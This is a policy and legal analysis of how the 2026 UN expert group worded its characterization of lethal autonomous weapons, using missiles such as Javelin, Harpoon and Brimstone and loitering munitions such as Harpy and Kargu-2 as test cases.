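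Israel preferred to keep the characteristics and remove the "set of potential targets". It thought that determining a set of potential targets might seem the same as determining a specific group of them, so a system could fall under both sentences at once. In den Bosch refused to separate the sentences, saying this would "tear apart the text". He was probably right that neither works alone. With only the first sentence, a weapon that attacks one chosen lorry might still count as autonomous, and with only the second, an owner could claim to have determined the target by loading a profile.

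South Africa made a different proposal, that a system should have to "positively identify" its target. It hoped this would add certainty and help with accountability. Norway agreed that states should require accurate identification, but noted that a weapon too crude to identify anything positively would then fall outside the description, even though it is more worrying than an accurate one. Putting a safety standard into a definition can therefore exempt the weapons that fail it from the rules.

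### Whether the weapon has to kill

The word "lethal" has been in the Group's title from the start, but delegations have never agreed on what it adds. On the morning of 31 August, the United States, India and Israel wanted the opening sentence to refer to engaging a target "with lethal force". India insisted on the phrase and was willing to give up subparagraph (b) in return. Russia went further and proposed "causing death to a person". Its delegate argued that the Group's mandate concerns lethal weapons and that, without such words, the description would cover attacks that only damage infrastructure. China wanted the text to cover only systems that are both designed to kill people and able to do so.

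Norway answered that attacks on infrastructure should be covered. It also found a logical problem in Russia's wording. If a system counts only when it causes a death, nobody can classify it until it has fired and the results are known. By then it is too late to apply any rule about testing the weapon or where a commander may use it. In Norway's view, "lethal" describes at most a capacity, which the category's name already conveys.

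Austria objected that humanitarian law has no category of lethal weapons, and Switzerland said that the law protects objects as well as people. A civilian whose house is destroyed by an autonomous weapon has reason to want rules even if nobody is hurt. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb in an attack and survived. These objections are strong against Russia's wording but weaker against "with lethal force", which can refer to the kind of force rather than its result.

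That afternoon, In den Bosch tried to include each side's wording in a compromise that put "with lethal force" in the opening sentence and kept (b), under which a system stays in the category even if nobody dies. According to the United Nations transcript, he told Panama bluntly that he needed the phrase to get consensus. When Austria said that the term would create uncertainty, he borrowed a definition from criminal law: force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury.

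Several delegations thought that the opening sentence now contradicted (b). South Korea gave the best answer, which was that a system that *can* engage with lethal force has the capacity to do so, and (b) merely adds that this capacity need not result in a death every time. Australia had made a similar point earlier in the day. Pakistan accepted "lethal force" on the same understanding, provided that (b) stayed in.

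Other delegations proposed milder wording. Switzerland suggested "with force", and the United States was open to it. Brazil preferred "physical force", which would leave out systems that have no physical effect, and asked delegations that wanted a stricter requirement which weapons they hoped to exclude. Russia had by then dropped "causing death to a person" but wanted "lethal consequences" or "lethal impact". By the end of the day the Chair had narrowed the options to "with lethal force" and "with force".

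Describing the text on 4 September, In den Bosch said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". Lethality therefore depends on the force a system can use, not on what happened to the people near the target. Most weapons that armies own easily meet this condition, because a warhead that can destroy a lorry can also kill its driver. The condition probably excludes radio jammers, and perhaps drones that catch other drones in nets. Russia's original wording could have excluded many more systems, including anti-tank weapons whenever the crew had already left the tank.

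Delegations may still disagree about whether the word should be there. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which describes this compromise rather well.

### What a weapon can do and what it is for

Israel and India also wanted to replace "can" with "designed to", although India said this was not a red line. Israel argued that definitions in weapons law usually refer to design because design shows what a weapon is for, and that the Convention's existing protocols already use such language. The argument has some merit, since a state reviewing a new weapon needs to know its intended use. States also want assurance that a device will not become a regulated weapon because somebody finds an unexpected use for it.

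But developers can describe a weapon's intended use in a way that suits them. Norway called intended use "a very fickle thing to prove" and noted that engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, which soldiers can use for various purposes. The developer of a drone that recognises and attacks vehicles could say the drone is meant to destroy equipment, even though there are people inside the vehicles. Switzerland feared that the change would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

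White phosphorus smoke shells fall outside the Convention's incendiary protocol in this way, because it covers only munitions primarily designed to burn. India replied that "designed to" is easier to meet than "primarily designed to", and that the word "primarily" had caused the disputes. A shell can indeed have two designed functions but only one primary function. However, the developer would still decide how to describe the design under the looser wording.

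In den Bosch was unusually frank about his own view of the phrase "designed to". He said it appears in another protocol, but not in the one he keeps above his bed. His example was the 88-millimetre gun, which engineers designed to shoot at aircraft but soldiers found very effective against tanks. A definition based on design purpose would have misclassified the gun once crews began using it in that role.

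China tried again that afternoon with a stricter version, which covered only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China argued that if the capability to kill were enough, a device meant mainly to mark targets or light up a battlefield would count as a lethal autonomous weapon, because it could, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill somebody. But to count, the device would also have to identify, select and engage a target by itself, which a flare that falls on a soldier does not do. China's wording would have excluded any weapon whose developer could say that its main purpose was to destroy vehicles or missiles.

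The Chair's compromise replaced "can identify" with components that "operate together to identify", which nearly reintroduced design purpose unintentionally. Ireland noted that "to" might refer to what the designers intended. India liked the new phrase for much the same reason, as a middle way between "designed to" and "can". Britain, Russia, the United States and Pakistan asked for "can" to return. The Chair was inclined to agree, and by 4 September the wording was "is capable of".

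A test of capability also has a weakness, because modern weapons can gain abilities through software. The border gun in the earlier example is capable of firing alone if an officer only has to turn a switch. The answer is less clear if the manufacturer sells the automatic mode as an update that the army has not bought, or if the software is on board but locked with a password that only the manufacturer knows. The words "is capable of" seem to refer to the system as it exists now, with every mode that its users can turn on. On that reading, the gun would enter the category on the day the army installed the update, and an inspector who examined it a week earlier would have reached the opposite answer.

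### Where one system ends

A state could avoid the characterization altogether by treating the components of a weapon as separate systems. An air-defence battery may have its radar on one lorry, its command post in another and its launchers a kilometre away. The radar does not fire anything, and the launcher may not be able to identify a target. No single unit identifies, selects and engages a target, but together they may do all three without human intervention.

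Russia, which seldom asks for a broader text, wanted the description to cover single systems whose parts are in separate units, with some parts attacking and others selecting targets or exercising command. The Chair tried to cover these with the phrase "functionally integrated". In the draft of 18 December 2025, which the GGE on LAWS used as its basis for the new year, the phrase modified the whole "combination of one or more weapons and technological components". By June 2026 it modified only the components, as a quotation in a working paper by Sari (2026) shows. Russia wanted it moved back in front of "combination", or another phrase with the same effect.

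Israel had the opposite worry, that "functionally integrated" would cover the many outside sources of information a weapon relies on, merely because they had some function in an attack. A missile may use satellite navigation, a digital map and a weather forecast, but it would be odd to call the weather service part of a lethal autonomous weapon. Israel therefore suggested covering a weapon and its "integral" components. India had a related concern about civilian technology. Many components have more peaceful uses than military ones, and India asked for a paragraph to protect the peaceful uses.

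The United States proposed referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to perform the three tasks, which shifted the focus from each component to the system. Israel was prepared to consider this. In den Bosch chose the plainer "operate together" in his compromise. Britain preferred it because "functionally integrated" has no settled meaning, and France and Brazil agreed that it would still cover a system in several pieces. Pakistan accepted it on the express understanding that the components need not be in a single device. The United Arab Emirates found the old phrase more precise, and Bangladesh worried that the new one could be unclear when applied to networks. By evening the Chair considered "can operate together" very close to consensus.

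The plain wording works well for the air-defence battery but less well for software that recommends targets. Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that merely supply information to an autonomous weapon. That exclusion is easy to apply when an analyst reads the software's list and passes one name to a drone crew. If the software instead sends its choice straight to the drone, which then attacks, the software has selected the target. Calling the software an information source would make the drone look like a weapon that only engages targets it is given. The first question in the test should cover this arrangement if everybody asks it honestly, because the software and the drone operate together with no person between them.

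### What the Chair put on the record

Paragraph 25 was unfinished until almost the last moment. When the Chair circulated a revised draft of the whole report on Thursday 3 September, he asked delegations to leave that paragraph alone because "we are still doing some thinking on that", according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. On Friday he showed the text on a screen and asked for a formal session so that he could record how the Group understood it.

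His main point was that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose for which it was designed. The Group had considered proposals in those terms and had not adopted them. He also said that delegates should read the opening sentence and (b) together, so that (b) confirms the breadth of the opening sentence. He explained that the people behind the attack must themselves have determined the "specific group of targets", and that a category within which the system chooses does not qualify.

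The statement makes it hard for a government to argue that its autonomous drone is outside the category because its main job is reconnaissance, or because its designers intended it to attack only empty vehicles. If the drone can find, choose and attack a target with lethal force, it meets the first three conditions.

The statement's legal weight is uncertain. In den Bosch made it orally before the adoption, and a chair's explanation does not bind states as an agreed treaty text would. Lawyers consult the drafting history when a treaty's words are ambiguous, so the statement could matter if states ever copy paragraph 25 into a treaty. It carries more weight because he spoke in a formal session and put on record that the alternatives had been rejected, as well as which words had been chosen.

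According to the United Nations transcript, only Türkiye took the floor when the Chair invited comments. Its delegate said of paragraph 25 that the characterization is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. China, which had asked on the Monday for primary function to be part of the test, did not respond. Its silence allowed the Group to move on to adoption, but does not prevent China from making the same proposal in 2027.

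## Fire-and-forget missiles that lock on before or after launch

The Group seems to have had fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance after launch, in mind when it excluded attacks on a specific target that people have chosen. Brazil said on 31 August that the exclusion in subparagraph (a) was there to leave out these weapons, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting. Fire-and-forget weapons find their targets in different ways, and the exclusion fits some of them much better than others.

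### How a seeker finds a target

A homing missile's seeker detects the target and tells the steering where it is. There are four common types:

- An infrared seeker detects heat. Older ones follow the hottest spot in view, while newer ones form a picture in which a tank has a recognisable shape.
- An active radar seeker sends out its own radio pulses and measures the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but the picture is often coarse, and a ship may be little more than a strong echo.
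- A passive radar seeker follows the target's own transmissions. It could attack the radar lorry in the valley, although it may lose the lorry if the crew switches the radar off.
- A semi-active seeker follows the reflection of a laser or radar beam that somebody points at the target. Such a missile is not fire-and-forget if the operator has to keep the beam in place until impact.

A seeker can detect only what lies within its field of view. The width of that view is twice the distance multiplied by the tangent of half the viewing angle. A heat camera with a two-degree view covers a width of 70 metres at a distance of two kilometres. A radar seeker that sweeps 30 degrees to each side covers a width of about 23 kilometres at a distance of 20 kilometres. The target must also be close enough to detect and must stand out from its background. These limits define the area in which the seeker can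 acquire a target, which the American directive calls the acquisition basket.

Some missiles have to fly a long way before the target is in that area. They usually navigate by measuring their own acceleration and rotation, often with help from satellites. If the target moves, the launching crew or another aircraft may send a mid-course update, a radio message with a newer position. For example, a fighter that launches the American AMRAAM at another aircraft can track the target with its radar and send corrections until the missile is near enough to use its own small radar.

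Once the seeker has locked on, most missiles use a method called proportional navigation to hit a target that may be moving. If the direction from the missile to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. The missile therefore measures how fast that direction is rotating and turns faster, typically by a factor of three to five, until the rotation stops. Even very sophisticated steering does not affect the classification, because guiding a missile is not one of the three functions.

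### Javelin, Harpoon and Brimstone

The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder, locks on before launch. The gunner finds a tank in the sight, switches to the picture from the missile's heat-imaging seeker, and adjusts a frame until it fits around the tank. The seeker stores that part of the picture and starts to follow it. The gunner fires only after this, and can take cover at once while the missile keeps following that patch. The software can follow the patch without identifying it as a tank, and would follow a lorry or a bunker if the gunner had put the frame there.

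The Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile with a range of more than 120 kilometres, locks on after launch. Its crew usually fires at a ship far beyond the horizon, which the seeker cannot detect at launch. They enter the ship's estimated position, and the missile flies towards it low over the water. Near that position its radar switches on, searches, and locks on to an echo that fits its settings. The crew can widen or narrow the search area depending on how sure they are of the position. If they know only the enemy ship's direction, they can fire along that bearing and have the radar switch on early, so that the missile attacks a ship it finds on the way.

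Unlike the other two missiles, the British Brimstone was built so that a pilot can fire it at an area without having seen any particular vehicle there. Aircraft carry it for use against armoured vehicles. Its radar works at a very short wavelength, which gives enough detail to compare an object with stored radar signatures of these vehicles. The crew can set where the search begins, so that the missile ignores vehicles short of that line, and the missile can destroy itself if it finds nothing suitable. Britain later added a laser mode for Afghanistan, where the rules for its forces required a person to pick out the target. A Brimstone with both modes can attack a vehicle that an operator has marked with a laser or search for a vehicle by type.

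All three missiles are fire-and-forget in at least one mode, so the term is little help in determining who chose the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) lists certain fire-and-forget guided missiles as semi-autonomous under US policy, but they qualify only if an operator has selected the target.

### How far a target can move

The longer the interval between the last human look at a target and the seeker's lock-on, the less the crew knows about what the seeker will find. If the target may have gone in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by that interval. The expected number of other objects in the circle is its area multiplied by the density of traffic.

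If a Javelin takes fifteen seconds to reach a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour, the tank moves 125 metres in that time. This hardly matters, because the seeker tracks the tank throughout the flight and does not have to find it again.

The numbers are larger for a ship. Suppose a patrol aircraft reports an enemy frigate, and a crew 100 kilometres away fires a Harpoon ten minutes later. At about 860 kilometres an hour, the missile takes seven minutes to get there, so it arrives seventeen minutes after the report. At 20 knots, or 37 kilometres an hour, the frigate could by then be up to 10.5 kilometres from where the aircraft saw it, anywhere in a circle of about 346 square kilometres. In a busy strait with one vessel for every 100 square kilometres, the crew should expect three or four other vessels in the circle. On an open ocean with one vessel for every 5,000 square kilometres, the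 expected number is 0.07, so the frigate is very probably alone.

A mid-course update makes this circle much smaller. If the patrol aircraft sends a new position one minute before the missile's radar switches on, the frigate can have moved only about 600 metres, so the circle covers 1.2 square kilometres. Even in the busy strait, the expected number of other vessels inside it falls to about 1/80. The crew can now be fairly sure which ship the missile will hit, even though the missile and its seeker are the same.

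Suppose the crew sets a Brimstone to look for tanks in an area five kilometres on each side, which contains four enemy tanks and fifty other vehicles, from tractors to ambulances. If the seeker recognises all four tanks and correctly rejects 98 per cent of the other vehicles, it will still mistake one of the fifty for a tank, on average. One in five of the objects that the missile might choose would then be something other than a tank.

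Vehicles can also enter the box after launch. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel one kilometre during a two-minute missile flight, so any vehicle within a kilometre of the box at launch could be inside it when the missile arrives. The crew would therefore have to know what was in an area of about 48 square kilometres, nearly twice the box's 25.

### The four questions applied to three attacks

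Three of the four questions drawn from paragraph 25 are about the system's extent, its three functions and its capacity for lethal force. The fourth is whether people determined the specific target or specific group of targets for this attack.

A Javelin already tracking a tank is the easiest case. The system consists of the missile, its launcher and its sight. It can engage a target with lethal force, but it cannot identify or select one by itself, because the gunner has to frame the target in the sight before firing. The Javelin therefore falls outside the characterization on the question about the three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging a target). It would still fall outside if following an image counted as identification, because the gunner chose that specific tank.

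If smoke hides the tank and the seeker shifts to a burning lorry nearby, the missile will hit something nobody chose. That is a malfunction, and it may raise questions about testing or the gunner's precautions. Like a ricochet from a rifle, it does not mean the weapon can select targets.

The frigate case is harder to classify. A Harpoon that searches for an echo and locks on to one can arguably perform all three functions. A seeker that accepts any sufficiently strong echo still arguably identifies a ship, because it compares the echo with a profile, even if that profile is only a few simple settings. An unusually crude profile is a poor reason to leave a weapon out. The warhead is plainly lethal, so the missile's classification depends on whether people determined the specific target.

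Subparagraph (a) of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) did not yet contain the exclusion, so it would probably have covered the Harpoon even when its crew was firing at one known frigate.

The September 2026 text excludes the attack on the frigate, provided that the crew has actually determined which ship the missile is to engage. The crew knows the ship, has a recent position for it, and has set the search so that the seeker should find it. But paragraph 25 sets no standard for how likely the seeker must be to find the right ship. The American directive at least requires crews to maximise the probability that the seeker will meet only selected targets. A government applying paragraph 25 could claim to have determined the specific target when it fired into the busy strait, with three or four other vessels nearby, using a position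 seventeen minutes old.

A more sensible test would be whether the crew had good grounds to expect the seeker to find the chosen ship and nothing else that fitted its settings. Under that test, the characterization excludes the attack on the open ocean and the attack in the strait with a late update. The attack in the strait without an update is a doubtful case. The characterization covers a Harpoon fired along a bearing at whatever ship comes first, unless the crew has other information that singles out one ship.

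What counts as part of the system can also matter here. If a person in the patrol aircraft tracks the frigate and sends its new position, the update supports a human's choice of target. If software in the aircraft compares several ships and redirects the missile to a different one, the software and the missile are operating together, and no person has chosen the new target.

The Brimstone in its search mode meets the first three conditions without much argument. It can meet them even when its operator uses the laser, although the laser-guided attack is excluded because a person has marked the vehicle. When the pilot instead fires at any tank inside the box, nobody has picked out a vehicle. That attack can be excluded only if "the tanks in this box" are a specific group of targets, and delegations spent much of 31 August arguing about what counts as such a group.

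### Where to put the word "specific"

The June draft excluded a system when personnel determined "the specific target or group of targets". It was not clear whether "specific" also applied to the group of targets. On 11 August the Chair, In den Bosch, proposed changing the phrase to "specific target or specific group of targets". He told the Group that this was only a change of style, since the existing text was already meant to cover both.

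The ICRC wanted "specific" moved so that the phrase read "group of specific targets". It reasoned that humanitarian law allows attacks only on specific military objectives, so each objective must be specific even if it is next to others. Otherwise, it feared, a state could read "group of targets" as a category, such as tanks in general. A weapon that selected the individual tank after a person had chosen only the category would then fall outside the description, though the ICRC thought it should definitely count as autonomous.

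Other delegations had similar reasons. Switzerland thought a specific group could mean "all tanks in a populated area over an extended period of time". Austria saw the ICRC's order as a clarification that would stop anyone from applying the phrase to a broad class from which the system could choose. Norway understood the exclusion to cover only highly individualised targets, or groups of such targets, that an operator had selected in advance. Brazil worried about a conflict with the sentence before the exclusion, which keeps a system in the category when a human has merely determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh added that human control should not end once someone has defined a category.

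In den Bosch said he had chosen his word order deliberately. He argued that if every member of the group had to be a specific target, each would be an individual target and the word "group" would add nothing. The sentence might as well refer to "the specific target or targets". Japan and South Korea agreed that the ICRC's version made part of the phrase redundant.

His point about grammar was sound, but it was hardly a reason to reject what the ICRC wanted. Mexico proposed the shorter phrase, "specific target or targets". Pakistan had already asked that morning to return to this wording because it avoided the question of groups. The Chair had suggested it in March, and Austria and Switzerland said they could support it. By the end of the day, In den Bosch had listed it as one of two options, alongside his own text.

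The choice between the two wordings affects which attacks the characterization covers. Suppose scouts watch twelve vehicles leave a village in a column and recognise eight of them as tanks, but cannot make out the rest. A pilot then fires a Brimstone at the column, and the missile selects one of the vehicles. The personnel have determined a specific group, because they know which column they are attacking, but not a group of specific targets, because nobody has singled out every vehicle in it. The Chair's wording excludes this attack from the characterization, and the ICRC's probably does not.

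A practical argument for the Chair's version is that a pilot who fires several missiles at a column may be unable to assign a vehicle to each. An army that had to treat the attack as autonomous for that reason might see little difference between it and the artillery attacks it has always made. But the ICRC's version shows where the commander's knowledge is incomplete. If one of the four unrecognised vehicles is a bus full of villagers, nobody has decided that it is a target. Whichever wording the Group used, humanitarian law would require the attackers to do what is feasible to find out what the vehicles are.

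Russia's position is unclear. Its delegate said that Russia could accept the Chair's addition as a compromise but could not accept "group of specific targets". He argued that a whole group might then count as a target, and nobody would have to ensure that the weapon acquired each element of it. That sounds much more like an objection to the wording Russia was accepting. There may have been an error in the interpretation or the automatic transcript. Shortly afterwards, Brazil counted Russia among the delegations that agreed with the ICRC. In the afternoon, Russia said it could accept the Chair's revised version of (a) if everyone else did.

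### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan raised a problem that moving one word does not solve. Its delegate said that, in practice, armed forces determine groups of targets by their characteristics. A commander who orders an attack on "the enemy's self-propelled guns" names a group by describing what its members have in common. If such a description is enough to make a group specific, the exclusion removes nearly everything that the sentence before it covers. For Pakistan, the worst case was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and for a long time, which it called the kind of system that had led to the Group's mandate.

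Pakistan preferred to drop groups but would accept the Chair's text if the record showed that a group determined *solely* by target characteristics was not a specific group.

The objection is a good one, but it does not prove that groups can never be specific, because people can also identify a group by its place and history. "The column that our scouts saw leaving the village at noon" describes particular vehicles, and a tank of the same model that was elsewhere at noon is not one of them. The scouts still needed characteristics to recognise the tanks, and the seeker needs them to find the tanks, but place and history determine which vehicles belong to the group.

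Norway made much the same distinction the next morning. After listening to the Chair and talking to other delegations during the break, it was willing to accept his word order, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. Norway now understood the exclusion to cover one highly individualised target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate. It would also cover one group whose members are together in space and time, such as a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, even if nobody has singled out each tank. A vehicle would not belong to a specific group merely because it was an enemy vehicle.

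On Norway's reading, a weapon sent after three particular enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would fall inside the characterization, even though an operator chose each of them. The exclusion covers a weapon sent after one chosen target or one group in the same place, and these three are neither. Norway's delegate accepted this odd result, which the phrase "specific target or targets" would have avoided.

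### Whether the crew must also determine the moment

In den Bosch's revised text of 31 August added another condition to the exclusion, requiring personnel to determine the specific target or group "and the moment of engagement". He was responding to Brazil. It accepted that existing fire-and-forget weapons run briefly and leave the operator with a fair idea of the circumstances, but it worried about munitions that can search for hours.

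Türkiye objected that the addition would bring fire-and-forget missiles back into the category. It compared the exclusion to an exit door that fewer systems would get through, because people would now have to choose the timing as well as the target. Nigeria and Belgium seem to have thought the proposal would exclude more weapons. Türkiye was right about the logic, because adding a second condition with "and" can only narrow an exclusion.

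Several states pointed out that crews cannot meet the condition even with ordinary weapons. Singapore mentioned missiles and torpedoes, whose targets move, so nobody can determine at launch exactly when they will hit. India gave the example of cruise missiles, where the crew may know the target in advance but not the moment of impact. Britain made the same point about precision-guided munitions. The Harpoon crew in the earlier example might predict the time of impact to within a minute or so, but not to the second.

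Delegations then tried to find words that would cover the crew's knowledge without demanding a stopwatch:

| Proposal | From | Effect on the attack on the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| "moment of engagement" | The Chair | Probably fails if it means the exact moment |
| "circumstances of engagement" | Britain, following Brazil | Depends on how much the crew knows about nearby shipping |
| "timing of the attack" | United States | Excluded, since the crew plans the launch and knows the flight time |
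| "anticipated circumstances", to be taken into account | Singapore | Excluded if the crew considered the shipping it expected |
| The moment *may* be taken into account | China | No firm condition |
| No addition | Israel | Excluded if the crew chose the frigate |

Israel argued that a human makes the critical judgement by choosing the target, regardless of the timing. This is convincing for a missile that arrives in fifteen seconds. If the missile takes seventeen minutes to reach a target in a busy strait, the crew may have chosen the right frigate and still know very little about what is beside it when the missile arrives. Singapore's wording seems the most workable, because the crew would consider what they can reasonably expect without having to determine the weather or the enemy's next turn.

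Pakistan considered the Chair's addition the most important improvement in the text. It offered to drop its request about the word "specific" if the Group confirmed that personnel had to determine both the target and the moment. The two disputes were closely connected, because a loosely defined group of targets is less worrying if the attack has to happen at a known time, which gives the system less opportunity to choose among them.

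When In den Bosch explained paragraph 25 on 4 September, he put on record an understanding about who determined the targets. He did not mention the moment, timing or circumstances of an engagement.

### The Chair's recorded answer

In that statement, In den Bosch said the people behind the attack must have determined the group themselves, and that a category for the system to pick from would not be enough. According to the United Nations transcript, his example of a specific group was "a particular formation that the personnel identified".

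This gives the ICRC and Pakistan most of what they asked for, although it keeps the word "specific" where the Chair wanted it. The ICRC's example of tanks in general is a category, so a weapon that chooses among tanks is covered. Pakistan's munition, sent over a wide area against a type of object, is also covered.

The answer also places the plain version of the attack on the box inside the characterization. The pilot has specified a type of vehicle and an area, but has not identified any vehicle or formation in it. The Brimstone determines which objects in the box fit the profile and which one to attack. The boundary narrows the category, but the system still chooses within it. The American directive leads to the same result, because a model of tank is not a specific target group under the directive either.

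The case is less clear if the crew knows more. Suppose a drone filmed four tanks parked in a farmyard two minutes ago, and the crew draws a box 200 metres wide around the yard. The crew has identified those four tanks and is using the box only to point the missile at them, so they should count as a specific group, even though the missile picks which one to hit. In the five-kilometre box, by contrast, the missile could hit a tank that nobody had seen.

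The Chair's example makes a case between these two harder to classify, because in military language a formation can be a brigade with dozens of tanks, spread over many kilometres. If intelligence officers report that a particular brigade is somewhere in the large box, the commander could order an attack on "the tanks of that brigade" and claim to have identified a particular formation. The missile would receive the same coordinates and radar signatures as in the plain version. It cannot distinguish one brigade's tanks from another's, so it would be just as likely to attack a tank from another unit, or a captured one that the commander's own side was driving.

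Norway's reading would rule out this claim if the brigade's vehicles were scattered, because it requires the members of a group to be together in space and time. In den Bosch's statement does not require this, but it does require the personnel to have determined the grouping *themselves*. A commander who knows only that a brigade is somewhere within 25 square kilometres has arguably just named the group and left the choice of tanks to the missile. That is the better reading, because otherwise almost any category could become a specific group once somebody looked up which enemy unit was in the area.

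To apply the exclusion honestly, a state could ask its crews what they knew at launch: which vehicles they had seen, how long ago, and whether the seeker could reach anything else that matched. The crew in the farmyard case could produce two minutes of drone film, while the crew in the brigade case would have a map with a unit symbol that might be several hours old.

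## Loitering munitions that search for hours

A Javelin missile reaches a tank in about fifteen seconds, and a Harpoon needs about seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. A loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait over or search an area before it strikes, may stay in the air for hours. European Security & Defence, a defence trade magazine, writes that such drones can patrol a sector until they sight a target valuable enough to attack, and then in effect become guided munitions. A crew can therefore launch one before anybody knows where the target is, or whether there is one. Even if the crew chooses a target before launch, the drone may strike it long after anyone last looked at it.

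### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a small propeller aircraft with a 32-kilogram warhead, in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew loads a search area and a list of radar signals and fires it from a canister on a lorry, after which no operator takes part. The Harpy flies to the area and circles, while a receiver in its nose picks up radar transmissions and compares them with the list. When one matches, the Harpy dives at the source. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy can break off and resume its search. If it finds nothing before its fuel runs low, it destroys itself.

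In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, compared the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fires it without knowing of a particular radar will probably waste it. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so its crew only need to suspect that there are radars in the area. At 185 kilometres an hour, it flies some 460 kilometres in that time. If its receiver can detect a radar ten kilometres to either side, one Harpy could search about 9,200 square kilometres, roughly the area of Cyprus.

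The same company's Harop looks similar but normally has an operator. It carries a daylight and thermal camera and sends the video back by radio. The operator finds a target on the screen and orders the attack. During the dive, the operator can still call off the attack and send the Harop back to circling.

The Kargu-2, a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, is much smaller than either. Published figures for all three vary with the version and the year of the brochure.

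| | Harpy | Harop | Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the air | More than 2.5 hours, or up to 9 in the current version | 6 hours in older figures, 9 in newer ones | About half an hour |
| Range | About 500 km in the original version | About 200 km with a direct video link | 5 to 10 km |
| What its sensor detects | Radar transmissions | Visible light and heat | Visible light and heat |
| Who normally picks the target | The munition | The operator | The operator, according to the manufacturer |

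The Group's characterization covers a Harpy sent by its crew to search an area. The Harpy identifies a radar by its signal, selects it and attacks it, and the warhead can kill people working beside the radar. The crew has supplied only a list of signals, which is a target profile even if the list is precise. A Harop attack falls outside the characterization if an operator finds a particular lorry on the screen and orders the strike.

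According to some accounts, the Harop also has a radar receiver and can attack without an operator. If so, it meets the first three conditions of the characterization even when an operator makes every decision, because "is capable of" describes the system rather than a particular attack. The strike on the lorry would still fall outside the characterization, but only because a person chose the lorry, and the army might have to show that someone did.

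### A way of flying

The term "loitering munition" describes how a weapon flies and gives very little information about who chooses the target. Some loitering munitions do not search for targets. European Security & Defence counts the Iranian Shahed drones among the larger loitering munitions, although it also describes them as flying by satellite and inertial navigation to fixed infrastructure. A drone flying to the coordinates of a power station does not identify or select anything, and it hardly loiters. The magazine also treats the small piloted drones in Ukraine as improvised loitering munitions, though their pilots steer them by video through doorways and into open hatches.

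Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that any system could be an autonomous weapon if its users set it to work that way, so autonomous weapons are not a class like landmines or drones. For the campaign, a system is an autonomous weapon if the object, exact time and exact place of its attack are "determined by sensor processing, not by humans".

This is sensible, but it makes the facts harder to establish after an attack. Investigators who find the wreckage of a loitering munition can usually identify the model, but the wreckage may not show whether an operator was watching the video when the munition dived.

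### Two surveys and the evidence since

Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to count such systems in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI. They collected public information on 381 weapons and other military systems with some autonomous function. Most of the loitering munitions they found flew under remote control. Only four in service, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves: the Harpy, the newer Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The Harop's inclusion shows how much the count depends on whether one classifies systems by what they can do or by how their users normally operate them.

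Six years later, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts looked more closely at the operators. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions from open sources and studied how armed forces had used such weapons in Libya, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and in Ukraine. Most manufacturers said that a human operator authorises each strike. But Bode and Watts found that the software in some munitions can identify, track and select a target for the operator to approve, and that some manufacturers hinted at an ability to attack without approval. They concluded that operators may not always be able to check a target by eye before the strike.

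The 24 munitions in the second study are a sample of loitering munitions of every kind, so the two studies do not show a rise from four autonomous munitions to 24. The class did grow quickly in those years, however. Research by Gettinger, which Bode and Watts cite, found that fewer than ten states produced loitering munitions in 2017 and almost 24 did by mid-2022.

Both studies also had to rely heavily on what manufacturers publish. Companies have reason to advertise autonomy to armies that worry about jamming, but to stress human control when journalists ask about killer robots. The same product can therefore seem more or less autonomous depending on which of its maker's statements a researcher reads.

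The evidence since then is more scattered but suggests autonomy in targeting is spreading. Jamming is the main reason. An operator who has to approve a strike needs a radio link at the end of the flight, which may be hours after launch and deep in enemy territory. According to European Security & Defence, some loitering munitions carry a database that lets them identify targets and strike even when jamming has cut the link. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets with an onboard computer. The agency could examine captured drones, but it was describing an enemy's weapon, and its account does not establish how often Russian crews let the drone select targets.

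Pakistan's army said on 8 May 2025 that it had shot down 25 Indian Harops, and India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. These statements don't establish whether operators chose each radar by video, which would determine how the characterization applies to the Harop.

According to the United Nations transcript, Stop Killer Robots told the Group on 31 August 2026 that reports of autonomous weapons being used and tested on the battlefield were rising. The campaign said that some of these systems could detect and kill people autonomously, and that there had also been reports of civilian casualties. The statement included no specific cases, so it is weak evidence by itself.

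### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that a loitering munition attacked people on its own comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the country's arms embargo. In its March 2021 report, the Panel wrote that as the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel wrote that these systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. When journalists noticed the passage that May, some headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous drone.

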